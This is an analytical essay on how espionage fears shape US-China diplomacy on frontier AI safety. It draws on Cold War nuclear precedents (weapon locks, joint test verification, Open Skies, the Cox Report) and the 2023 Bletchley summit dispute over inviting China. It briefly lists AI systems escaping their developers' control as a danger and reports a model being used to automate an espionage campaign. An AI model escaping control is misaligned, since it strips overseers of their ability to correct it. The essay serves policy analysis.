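# Espionage Concerns and China's Part in International Diplomacy on Frontier AI Safety

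## What a rival can learn from safety talks

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write text and code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little guidance. Since 2023 governments have held summits and bilateral talks about the dangers of these models, which include automated cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and systems that escape their developers' control. China and the United States lead the field, so a safety agreement that leaves out either covers only part of the problem. Yet officials and commentators in each country suspect the other of joining the talks to pick up secrets or slow a competitor down. These suspicions have influenced who was invited, which governments signed and which subjects the negotiators avoided.

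### Why both governments treat frontier AI as strategic

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In China they include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Zhipu AI (maker of the GLM models). The American companies are ahead, but the size of their lead depends on the measure used. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, put the possible gap at up to nine months. It used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In early October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, had reported a performance gap of only about 3 percent, the smallest on record. That figure is hard to reconcile with the evaluations surveyed in *Why the US May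 Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay by Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). She writes that these evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones over the past year.

A lead of some months matters because of what governments expect to do with the models. *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (Axios, 2026) reports that people in Washington and Beijing increasingly view advanced AI as an economic engine, an intelligence tool and a potential cyber weapon. The US National Security Agency was already testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had accused Beijing of using its Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Some American companies have also begun to use their best models to train the next ones.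 Researchers and industry experts told the Los Angeles Times, for *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026), that the first company to master this could pull so far ahead that nobody else would catch up. Anyone who believes that will highly value information that shortens a rival's path by even a few months.

Much of the research on frontier AI models is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both protective or civilian ends and harmful or military ones. For example, a method for finding software flaws helps both engineers who want to fix them and attackers who want to exploit them. Safety research is often dual-use too, so the usual assumption that safety knowledge should circulate freely does not settle what to share with a rival.

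An AI developer's most concentrated secret is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Other secrets include the training methods, the data, the design of the computing clusters, and the security arrangements that protect all of these and the weights. Industrial espionage means taking such secrets covertly or unlawfully, for a rival firm or a state. A competitor can also gain some of a model's skill without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers.

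Governments also try to protect a lead with export controls, which forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries. The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Before the first global AI safety summit in 2023, GovAI's Garfinkel and Heim judged in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that such controls would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models. If so, export controls can give governments more time, but they cannot replace an agreement with China.

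### Endorsing a text, sitting in the room, working jointly

A government can take part in safety diplomacy by endorsing a text, attending talks, or working jointly with other governments. What a rival can learn differs a good deal among these, but people who argue about "engaging China" often don't say which they mean.

A joint declaration is a text that several governments endorse together, usually without legal force. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the best-known example in this field. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines terms that help to classify such texts. In the paper, coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals, independently and in parallel. Collaboration means that the parties pursue shared goals jointly. The paper uses "cooperation"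 to cover both.

Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed. The signatories reaffirmed a shared intent to guide the design and use of AI so as to harness its benefits for good, but they undertook no common work to act on it. Their example of collaboration involves two close allies. The AI Safety Institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom, government bodies that examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, test models jointly, and in December 2024 they published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model.

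These definitions sort activities by what the parties do together. Espionage also depends on what each party gets to see, so closed meetings need their own category. Delegates who only exchange views in private are doing no joint work, and by the standard of Bucknall and colleagues they may be doing no more than the signatories of a declaration, but they may still hear things that no declaration contains.

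Endorsing a declaration reveals the least to a rival, because the text is public and governments can read it without signing. Negotiators may learn something from the drafting, such as which phrases another delegation fights over, but that is knowledge about political priorities and can't help anyone build a better model. An objection to China's signature therefore has to rest on grounds other than theft, such as the prestige a signature confers or the weaker wording that more signatories may require.

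Closed briefings differ from publications because participants hold them to share what they would not publish. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) considers what Americans and Chinese can safely discuss in unofficial dialogues between experts who do not speak for their governments. It identifies two risks. "Proliferation" is the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" is, roughly, accidentally revealing what one side's systems can already do. For example, a company scientist might explain how her team stopped a model from helping to design a pathogen. If she describes the training method in detail, a listener may be able to use it for other purposes, which would be proliferation. If she mentions only how capable the model was before the fix, she reveals no method, but the listener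 learns how far the company has come.

The candour that creates a risk of leaks also makes these meetings useful. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who took part in several unofficial dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told KPBS, for *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), that people there can speak more frankly about sensitive issues and feel no need to reach a public consensus. Organisers can lower the risk of a leak by keeping to safe subjects, but this makes the conversation duller. Participants may also avoid sensitive subjects unprompted. Garfinkel and Heim list, as one drawback of inviting China to the 2023 summit, that some important topics would be discussed less freely with Chinese representatives present. They thought that side meetings of smaller groups could partly make up for this.

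Joint work can expose the most because the partners handle the same systems. Bucknall and colleagues describe four kinds of risk, ranging from speeding up a rival's progress to letting a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw. In one of their examples, inspectors who visit a data centre to check its computing power could note the exact hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. In another, a joint test may require privileged access to the model and the systems used to test it. Testers also use elicitation techniques, which draw the best possible performance out of a model on a dangerous task, and a technique that reveals hidden ability during a test can also make the model more capable in other uses. A mild example is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved language models' results on many tasks. Developers later wrote it into the standing instructions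 of some reasoning models.

How much partners reveal in a joint test depends on what they are testing. Checking a model for false or biased answers requires them to share little that is sensitive, but assessing its capacity for cyberattack may require them to reveal how they attack and what they are defending. An official's announcement alone is therefore not enough to judge how much exposure a plan involves. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a new dialogue with China that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Officials could do this by swapping written procedures that are already partly public or by examining an unreleased model together. An earlier American idea, which a source described to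 Reuters and The Korea Times carried in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026), was that American and Chinese companies should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The exposure there would also depend on how detailed the information was.

### Two suspicions

Western critics of engagement fear that China will use access to collect technology. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, told reporters in May 2026 that the Chinese government had used its AI safety meetings with the Biden administration primarily "to gather information about the United States", according to Axios. She added that Beijing often sent foreign ministry representatives who lacked technical knowledge of AI.

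The two parts of Hart's complaint are consistent only if the information was political. A diplomat with no grounding in machine learning can report what American officials worry about and where they disagree, but is poorly suited to stealing a training method. The official record slightly complicates her claim that the delegates lacked technical expertise. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the Chinese delegation to the Geneva talks of May 2024 also included the ministries of science and of industry and the national internet regulator. However, a list of ministries does not show how much their delegates knew, and Hart was describing a pattern across meetings.

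American officials seek the same kind of knowledge. Jeannette Chu, who was senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the renewed dialogue in July 2026 by saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that she also asked whether Americans wanted to give up the chance to understand and exploit Chinese vulnerabilities. If gathering information discredits a dialogue, it discredits American participation too. It seems more sensible to treat political intelligence as a normal product of diplomacy and to reserve the word espionage for the loss of protected technology.

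Evidence for that stronger charge would be a case in which a secret leaked through a meeting, a visit or a joint test. Accusations of theft by other routes are not evidence of this. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, and several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress came from distillation. Whoever is right, distillation requires access to a model's answers, not attendance at a summit. Such accusations do bear on whether Chinese companies can be trusted with more, but critics of engagement seldom ask the separate question of what a safety meeting would add to the access a determined rival already has.

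The Chinese side fears that safety limits are a means to hold China back. In May 2024 a commentator told the state-run Global Times, in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, that the United States tends to weaponise AI to keep its advantage and suppress China's development. In August 2026 a Chinese state-media account went further, describing the "control" that Americans propose as "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. A month later the Global Times called a proposal to slow frontier development a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The Foreign Ministry was more guarded. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition"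 would disrupt global governance, and he called for open and inclusive development, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua.

Some of the evidence for this suspicion comes from Americans. Bucknall and colleagues note that the US chip controls were explicitly meant to safeguard an American advantage in AI. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a key part of his slowdown proposal was to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. A Chinese official who reads this has some reason to think that American advocates of restraint want China to go first.

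Safety limits as such are not necessarily a pretext for containing China. Amodei also proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies and common standards among the leading developers, which would bind Anthropic and its American competitors. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared that regulation would cede ground to China, the Los Angeles Times reported, so it is hard to see a slowdown as his government's way of containing China. Chinese officials also treat the dangers as real. The week after Trump's remarks, China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and one US official thought it accurately reflected private thinking in Xi Jinping's government. The case for suspicion would be much stronger against a specific proposal that burdened Chinese developers and spared American ones. Chip controls do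 this, but they are trade rules that the United States imposes alone, and a declaration without legal force imposes no such rules.

A precaution against leaks can look like containment to China. If the organisers of a model test keep Chinese engineers out to protect a company's methods, Chinese officials can point to another set of standards that Americans wrote without them. If the organisers let the engineers in, American critics will ask what information they took home. Sarah Beran, who was the senior China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that AI is one of the hardest subjects for the two countries to discuss because of the fear of "being held back" and of each country using AI against the other.

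## How rivals shared nuclear safety technology, and how spying fears ended it

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials also had to decide how much to tell each other for their own safety. People who write about AI often cite three examples: a lock for nuclear weapons, a joint measurement of bomb tests, and surveillance flights with agreed cameras. American and Chinese weapons scientists held similar exchanges in the 1990s, but these collapsed after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

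### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. It guards against thieves and against a soldier or an ally who decides to use the weapon without orders. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons that the United States had placed, or would place, with NATO commands.

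Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared the basic designs of the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and they give two reasons why it could. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons. American officials had a selfish reason to want good locks on Soviet weapons, since a weapon fired without orders might well have hit the United States. They could also explain the principle of a coded lock while keeping their codes and warhead designs secret.

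China asked for similar help about two decades later and did not get it, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped build the later exchanges with China, so he has a stake in how people judge them. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, and he took the request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused on the grounds that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

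The legal argument looks weak. The treaty bars its nuclear-armed members from handing over nuclear weapons or helping states without them to build their own, but China had exploded its first bomb in 1964. A better argument would have been that designers had begun building the locks deep into the weapon to make them hard to bypass, and such a lock is harder to explain without also explaining part of the warhead. Hecker does not report that anyone in Washington argued this.

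In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for the Department of Energy on what they had learned about Chinese weapons. They concluded that China relied on strict handling to keep the weapons safe and had built few safety features into them. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at any single point. They also thought Russia might already have helped China with locks. If so, the American refusal had only delayed China in getting the technology.

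RAND, an American research organisation, applies this precedent to AI in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). RAND says the United States may again want to protect itself by making a competitor safer, but must take care not to advance China's AI capabilities. It suggests that discussing subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical matters. Taken strictly, this advice would have ruled out sharing the lock designs, which were technical but safe to share because the Americans could separate them from the rest of the weapon.

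### Measuring a rival's bomb test

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it by the late 1980s because they disagreed about how to check the size, or yield, of a test. Seismometers outside the testing country could detect the explosion. But Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all maintained that the United States could not be sure from such readings whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

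The Reagan administration wanted to measure the explosion at the site, using a technique called CORRTEX. In the set-up that *Test ban compliance* describes, technicians bury a cable in a deep hole roughly 50 feet from the bomb's hole. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it, and a suitcase-sized unit on the surface records how quickly this happens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave at first, so the technicians can work out the yield from the speed. Foreign technicians have to work close to the bomb, so *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* rates such methods as more intrusive than seismic ones.

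In September 1987 US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed in principle to test verification methods together, but not on which method to use. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva that year to help the diplomats. The two sides settled on experiments to compare the accuracy of the rival methods, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. By December they had agreed that each side could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. A statement issued that day (Reagan Library, 1988) said that the second would follow in September near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and that each country's scientists would be at the other's site to measure the yield and discuss the results.

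The choice of instrument limited what the visitors could learn. A CORRTEX cable measures the progress of a shock wave through rock, and the Reagan administration argued that this would reveal the yield without compromising other sensitive information about the bomb. The hosts took further precautions. A National Archives list of American files on the experiment includes a preliminary evaluation of an "Anti-Intrusion Device", a memo on "intrusiveness issues" and a record of items detained in Washington. The device's name suggests that it kept the visitors' equipment from picking up signals unrelated to the yield. Although the Americans withheld the bomb's design, they gave the Soviet team papers on timing measurements and five diskettes of data.

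Both governments accepted the intrusion because each got the same access in return and they needed a verification method that both trusted. The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with a new verification protocol. The experiment shows that rivals can handle equipment together beside one of their most secret objects if they first agree on the one quantity they want to measure.

### Cameras with a fixed resolution

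The Open Skies Treaty, which NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1992, put a similar limit on aerial photography. It allows members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but restricts the types of sensors they may carry and how much detail those sensors may record. Ordinary cameras may show objects no smaller than about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank's equipment.

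Bucknall and colleagues explain that the country under observation may inspect the aircraft before the flight to make sure that it is unarmed and carries only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolution. It may also supply its own aircraft for the visitors to use. Members share the photographs, so a small country without satellites can see the same evidence as a large one. Governments accepted the flights because they could make similar flights themselves, and because regular observation made them less likely to mistake an exercise for preparations for war.

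Limiting the detail in aerial photographs does not remove every fear of spying. When the United States announced in 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo complained that Russia had restricted flights over parts of its territory and appeared to be using the pictures to help it choose targets for missiles in the United States and Europe. Even cameras that met every technical rule could have produced pictures that helped a military planner. Russia left the treaty the following year.

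### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Contacts between the American and Chinese weapons programmes began with scientific visits, which both sides used to gather intelligence. While touring Lop Nur, Agnew told his hosts he was interested in geology. He took rock cores home, and Los Alamos analysed them to learn how the ground there carries seismic waves, which helps estimate the size of Chinese tests. In 1990 five Americans visited the same site. Hecker writes that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists, that the other three worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis, and that the Chinese knew this and let them in anyway.

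Hecker first went to China in March 1994. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American laboratories had begun helping Russian ones secure their nuclear material against theft, and he wanted to know whether China needed similar help. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found that safety and security practices were lax or nonexistent. In October he visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and came home with a list of subjects on which its scientists wanted to work with Los Alamos, including lasers, shock-wave physics and the protection of nuclear material. They were also interested in making weapons safer.

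Washington approved far less than this. The State Department limited the first projects to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and to safeguards, the measures that track nuclear material and reveal whether any is missing. Officials from six government bodies supervised the contacts. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The Department of Energy had also turned down a Chinese request to see the Nevada test site, although Americans had been to Lop Nur. Fear of spying had therefore narrowed the exchanges well before a scandal ended them.

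Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The participants discussed export controls, equipment for verifying arms control agreements, and ways to account for and guard nuclear material. Their most important joint activity was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 that showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to combine the equipment into a complete protection system. The Americans had much the same motive as with the locks, since thieves could use nuclear material stolen from a Chinese institute against anyone. The Americans could also teach China to count and guard its material without explaining how their own warheads worked.

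### The Cox Report and its critics

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The committee investigated whether two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed sensitive missile and space technology to China when Chinese rockets launched American satellites. Loral later paid $14 million and Hughes $32 million in penalties over export rules. In October 1998 the committee widened its inquiry to include the nuclear weapons laboratories.

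The accusation of nuclear spying dates to 1995, when a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan. He brought evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles, and some information about six other American warheads. The committee completed a classified version of its report in January 1999. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could copy elements of those designs in its next long-range missiles.

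In March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, whom officials named as Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged him with moving restricted data to an insecure computer, but never with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him on his release. The Times later admitted shortcomings in its coverage. Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, but he thinks Lee committed "egregious security violations" over many years.

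Scholars at Stanford University replied that the committee had made sweeping claims without giving readers enough evidence to judge how much China had learned from espionage and how much from open sources. They found that it had got some important facts wrong and drawn several unwarranted conclusions. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reported to the Director of Central Intelligence in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up its later weapons development. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads, and it saw no sign so far that the stolen data had changed the forces China had deployed. It also urged a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because those contacts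 might help with safety and with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Jeremiah panel's findings are a better guide than either the committee's alarm or a flat denial, because the panel accepted that the theft had happened and still considered what the contacts were worth. The informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshop, so the information he brought cannot have come from the workshops. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as a source of leaks. In 1997 the physicist Peter Lee, who was not related to Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to disclosing classified information about laser experiments to Chinese scientists on a trip to China in 1985, when he worked at Los Alamos. A scientific visit can therefore lead to the loss of a secret, though his trip was about a decade before the official exchanges.

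Hecker defends the exchanges, but part of his account supports their critics. He believes Chinese scientists cared less about particular weapons secrets than about how Americans organised their research, such as how the laboratories worked with universities and checked computer models against experiments. He thinks China later rebuilt its weapons academy along American lines. No classification rule covers that sort of knowledge, and visitors can pick it up on a proper tour. China also learned it from students and researchers who came home from American universities, so closing the laboratories to visitors could have stopped only part of the flow.

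### What the two countries lost

The exchanges stopped in 1999. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese, and the Chinese government broke off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. The United States lost one of its few views into China's weapons programme, along with early talks about warhead safety and verifying a nuclear test ban. China went ahead without American help, and Hecker judges that it now competes with the United States in most of the technologies for maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them, although it has far less test data. Its weapons academy had also been working with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s, and in 2020 the academy's president wrote to two of them about continuing cooperation.

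Attempts to restart the exchanges failed because the two sides could not agree on how to describe the old ones. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to the Chinese general in charge of weapons research that the Department of Energy was willing to resume. The general wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Brooks could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial", because officials still believed what the Cox Report had implied. The general would not give way, because the accusations had also hurt Chinese scientists by leading many people in China to think that the country's celebrated bomb designers had copied American work. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration would put both statements in writing, and the exchanges between the weapons laboratories never resumed.

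Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The two countries later opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. But Hecker does not know how much of this work reached the military sites, because the Americans had lost their direct contacts there. By 2026 strategic competition had derailed official work on nuclear security as well, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. In July NTI met Chinese experts at the same training centre for an unofficial dialogue.

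The worry about space technology that prompted the Cox inquiry continued after the inquiry ended. In 2011 Congress barred the space agency NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China, or on hosting official Chinese visitors, unless a later law specifically allowed it. This rule is called the Wolf Amendment, after Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind it. Congress soon added an exception for cases in which NASA certifies in advance that there is no risk of passing on technology or data that matters to national or economic security, which is hard to promise about any conversation between engineers. Congress has kept the restriction in later spending laws, so NASA's scientists need special permission for contacts that other American researchers can arrange themselves.

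### Where the comparison with AI fails

In the successful cases, the country that held the secret would also have suffered from its rival's accident or miscalculation. That country could also separate the useful information from the dangerous part, as when the Americans explained a lock but kept the warhead design secret. Where visitors brought equipment, the hosts could examine it instead of relying on promises. The work on nuclear material in the 1990s met the first two conditions fairly well, but it had too little political support to survive an accusation of spying. Hecker had backers in the Clinton administration, but the most supportive official left the Department of Energy in 1997, and in 1999 the exchanges had few defenders in Congress.

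The gap in experience between the partners also mattered. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so their scientists met roughly as equals. China had carried out about 45, and Hecker accepted that it would learn more from any joint work. American AI companies are also ahead of Chinese ones, though by months rather than decades, and American critics can likewise object that the weaker partner will gain more. That objection is less persuasive when the joint work concerns accidents that would harm both countries.

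AI is harder to share safely because software is easy to copy. A Soviet engineer who understood the principle of a permissive action link still had to build the locks and fit them to thousands of weapons, and all he gained was a lock. A Chinese or American engineer who obtains a training method can try it on her own model once she has the computing power, and someone who obtains model weights has the finished product. The early locks were also separate from the warhead, while AI safety methods are not always separate from the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also improves their performance. Later sections consider which kinds of AI safety research are easier to separate.

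The American government controlled its nuclear locks, test site and weapons laboratories, so it could decide on its own what to show the Soviet Union. But private companies own the leading American AI models. Officials who wanted to share a safety method with China would often need a company's consent, and the company would also have to consider what its American competitors might learn. Commercial interests can also lead companies to share too much. Loral and Hughes, which paid penalties after the Cox inquiry, had dealt with China because they wanted their satellites launched.

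## The Bletchley Park summit and the dispute over inviting China, 2023

In 2023 the British government organised the first global summit on AI safety. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at first planned to invite only "like-minded" countries. By September he had decided to invite China too, just as newspapers were reporting suspected Chinese spying in Parliament. China attended and endorsed the summit's joint declaration but had no part in the agreement on testing new models.

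### From "like-minded" countries to an invitation

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. Key countries, companies and researchers were to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor AI's worst risks, according to the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. His office said it would invite like-minded countries, which seemed to rule China out. On 8 June two senior MPs from his Conservative Party objected, as Devlin reported in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (2023). Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted every country to accept the rules from the start. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, said Britain needed to understand China's AI capabilities better, so she saw the summit partly as a way to learn about China.

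Sunak did not change his position at first. On 4 July MPs asked him whether the summit would be open to all nations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes China and Russia. He replied that an equivalent for AI was a long way off and that talking to like-minded countries was sensible for now, according to LBC's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* (2023).

In late August Politico reported that Britain would probably invite China after all, and that American and EU officials would have preferred a summit without China. A White House spokeswoman later said that the United States was "fine" with Chinese attendance. Japan's government thought it too early to bring China into top-level discussions before the G7 countries had reached an agreement of their own, according to a Nikkei report cited by the Global Times. UKTN's *China should be at UK’s AI summit,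 says Labour’s Darren Jones* (2023) reported that Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the business and trade committee, supported an invitation but conceded that tension between China and the United States would keep military AI off the agenda.

In September the Sunday Times revealed that in March, before Sunak announced the summit, police had arrested two British men on suspicion of spying for China. One of them, a researcher in Parliament, said he was "completely innocent". Heren reported in *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* (2023) that Sunak complained to the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, at the G20 summit in India about interference in British democracy, and that China called the accusations a "witch-hunt".

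On 19 September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Hughes (2023) reports in *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* that when reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman called it an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and said Britain engaged with it only when this served the British public. That week the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, told Politico that the government would not invite China "to every single part of the summit" (*U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China’s invitation to AI summit*, 2023).

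The Guardian reported that the government might admit Chinese officials only on the first of the two days. The newspaper's sources said that the restriction did not result directly from the arrest in the spying case. The dates support their account, because Sunak's office had been talking about like-minded countries since June and allies had expressed reluctance in August, before the arrests became public. The case probably made the restriction easier to defend to Conservative MPs.

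Prosecutors charged both men under the Official Secrets Act in April 2024, and both denied the charges. In September 2025, a few weeks before the trial was due, prosecutors dropped the case. The director of public prosecutions later explained that his staff had spent months asking the government for evidence that China had been a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences, and had not received it. Ministers had deliberately avoided the word "threat" in 2023. Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had been preparing to apply it to China, but Sunak preferred "epoch-defining challenge". No jury decided whether anyone had spied, and the accusations concerned political information from Parliament, not AI. The case therefore partly explains the mood in which MPs debated the invitation, but it is not evidence of what China might do at a summit.

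In October the head of MI5, the British domestic security service, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. RUSI's *Clear Five-Eyed Focus Needed on Communist Espionage and Subterfuge* called the claim unprecedented. The claim strengthened the general case for caution, but it was a less clear argument against inviting China to the summit, because a service that can contact thousands of people from abroad does not need to attend a conference to find informants.

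The dispute peaked on 26 October. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported that the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed China's acceptance that morning. Sunak then defended the invitation in a speech, and Liz Truss published a letter asking him to withdraw it. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that Chinese officials would attend the first day but not the second, which was for like-minded countries. Even then, Sunak could not say with complete certainty that they would come. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) suggested that China was keeping open the option of withdrawing late because the United States had just tightened its chip export controls.

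### The arguments for and against

Hardly anyone disputed Sunak's two premises, that AI does not respect borders and that China is one of the leading AI powers. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) concluded that no serious AI strategy was possible without at least trying to engage all of the leading AI powers. Hunt added that ignoring the world's second-biggest economy would help divide the world into separate regulatory systems, as had already happened with the internet.

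Truss replied that engagement would achieve nothing. She wrote that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law". Air Street Press, the publication of a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, had already offered some evidence for this view, arguing that China was still breaking market-opening commitments it had made on joining the World Trade Organization in 2001.

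The two sides in 2023 were often talking about different kinds of agreement. A record of broken promises is a good reason not to rely on a new one, but a weaker reason to refuse it when the other parties give up nothing in return. China would gain little by breaking a declaration without legal force while others kept to it. The objection would be much stronger against a treaty that limited how fast companies could develop models, because a country that cheated could overtake the others.

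Before the summit, participants in the GovAI workshop that Garfinkel and Heim describe pointed out that the OECD and the G7 would exclude China by default and that the United Nations might struggle to make progress. Several thought the summit might be the only chance to include China in productive talks. Participants also expected China to adopt global rules more readily if it could see itself as one of their creators, and thought its own AI policy would soon become harder to influence. They mentioned, as a sign of Chinese interest, that prominent academics in China had signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. One participant opposed inviting China, warning that it could make the summit less productive, and others acknowledged that it might put off other governments.

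Air Street thought the timing was a reason not to invite China. Experts in democratic countries had not yet agreed whether global governance should prevent catastrophes, set standards for fair use or widen access to AI, and Air Street considered it reckless to bring in "a motivated adversary" at that stage. The Japanese government reportedly took a similar view. But the democracies could have worked on their own agreement in smaller sessions while all the guests discussed a broader text. The claim that the summit was the only chance to talk with China also proved too strong, since Chinese and American officials met for AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.

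Truss and Air Street also questioned China's motives. Truss wrote that the Chinese government saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security", according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. Air Street cited Chinese rules that require generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and forbid anything that might subvert state power. It concluded that these rules served political control more than safety, and that nobody should expect China to be an honest partner.

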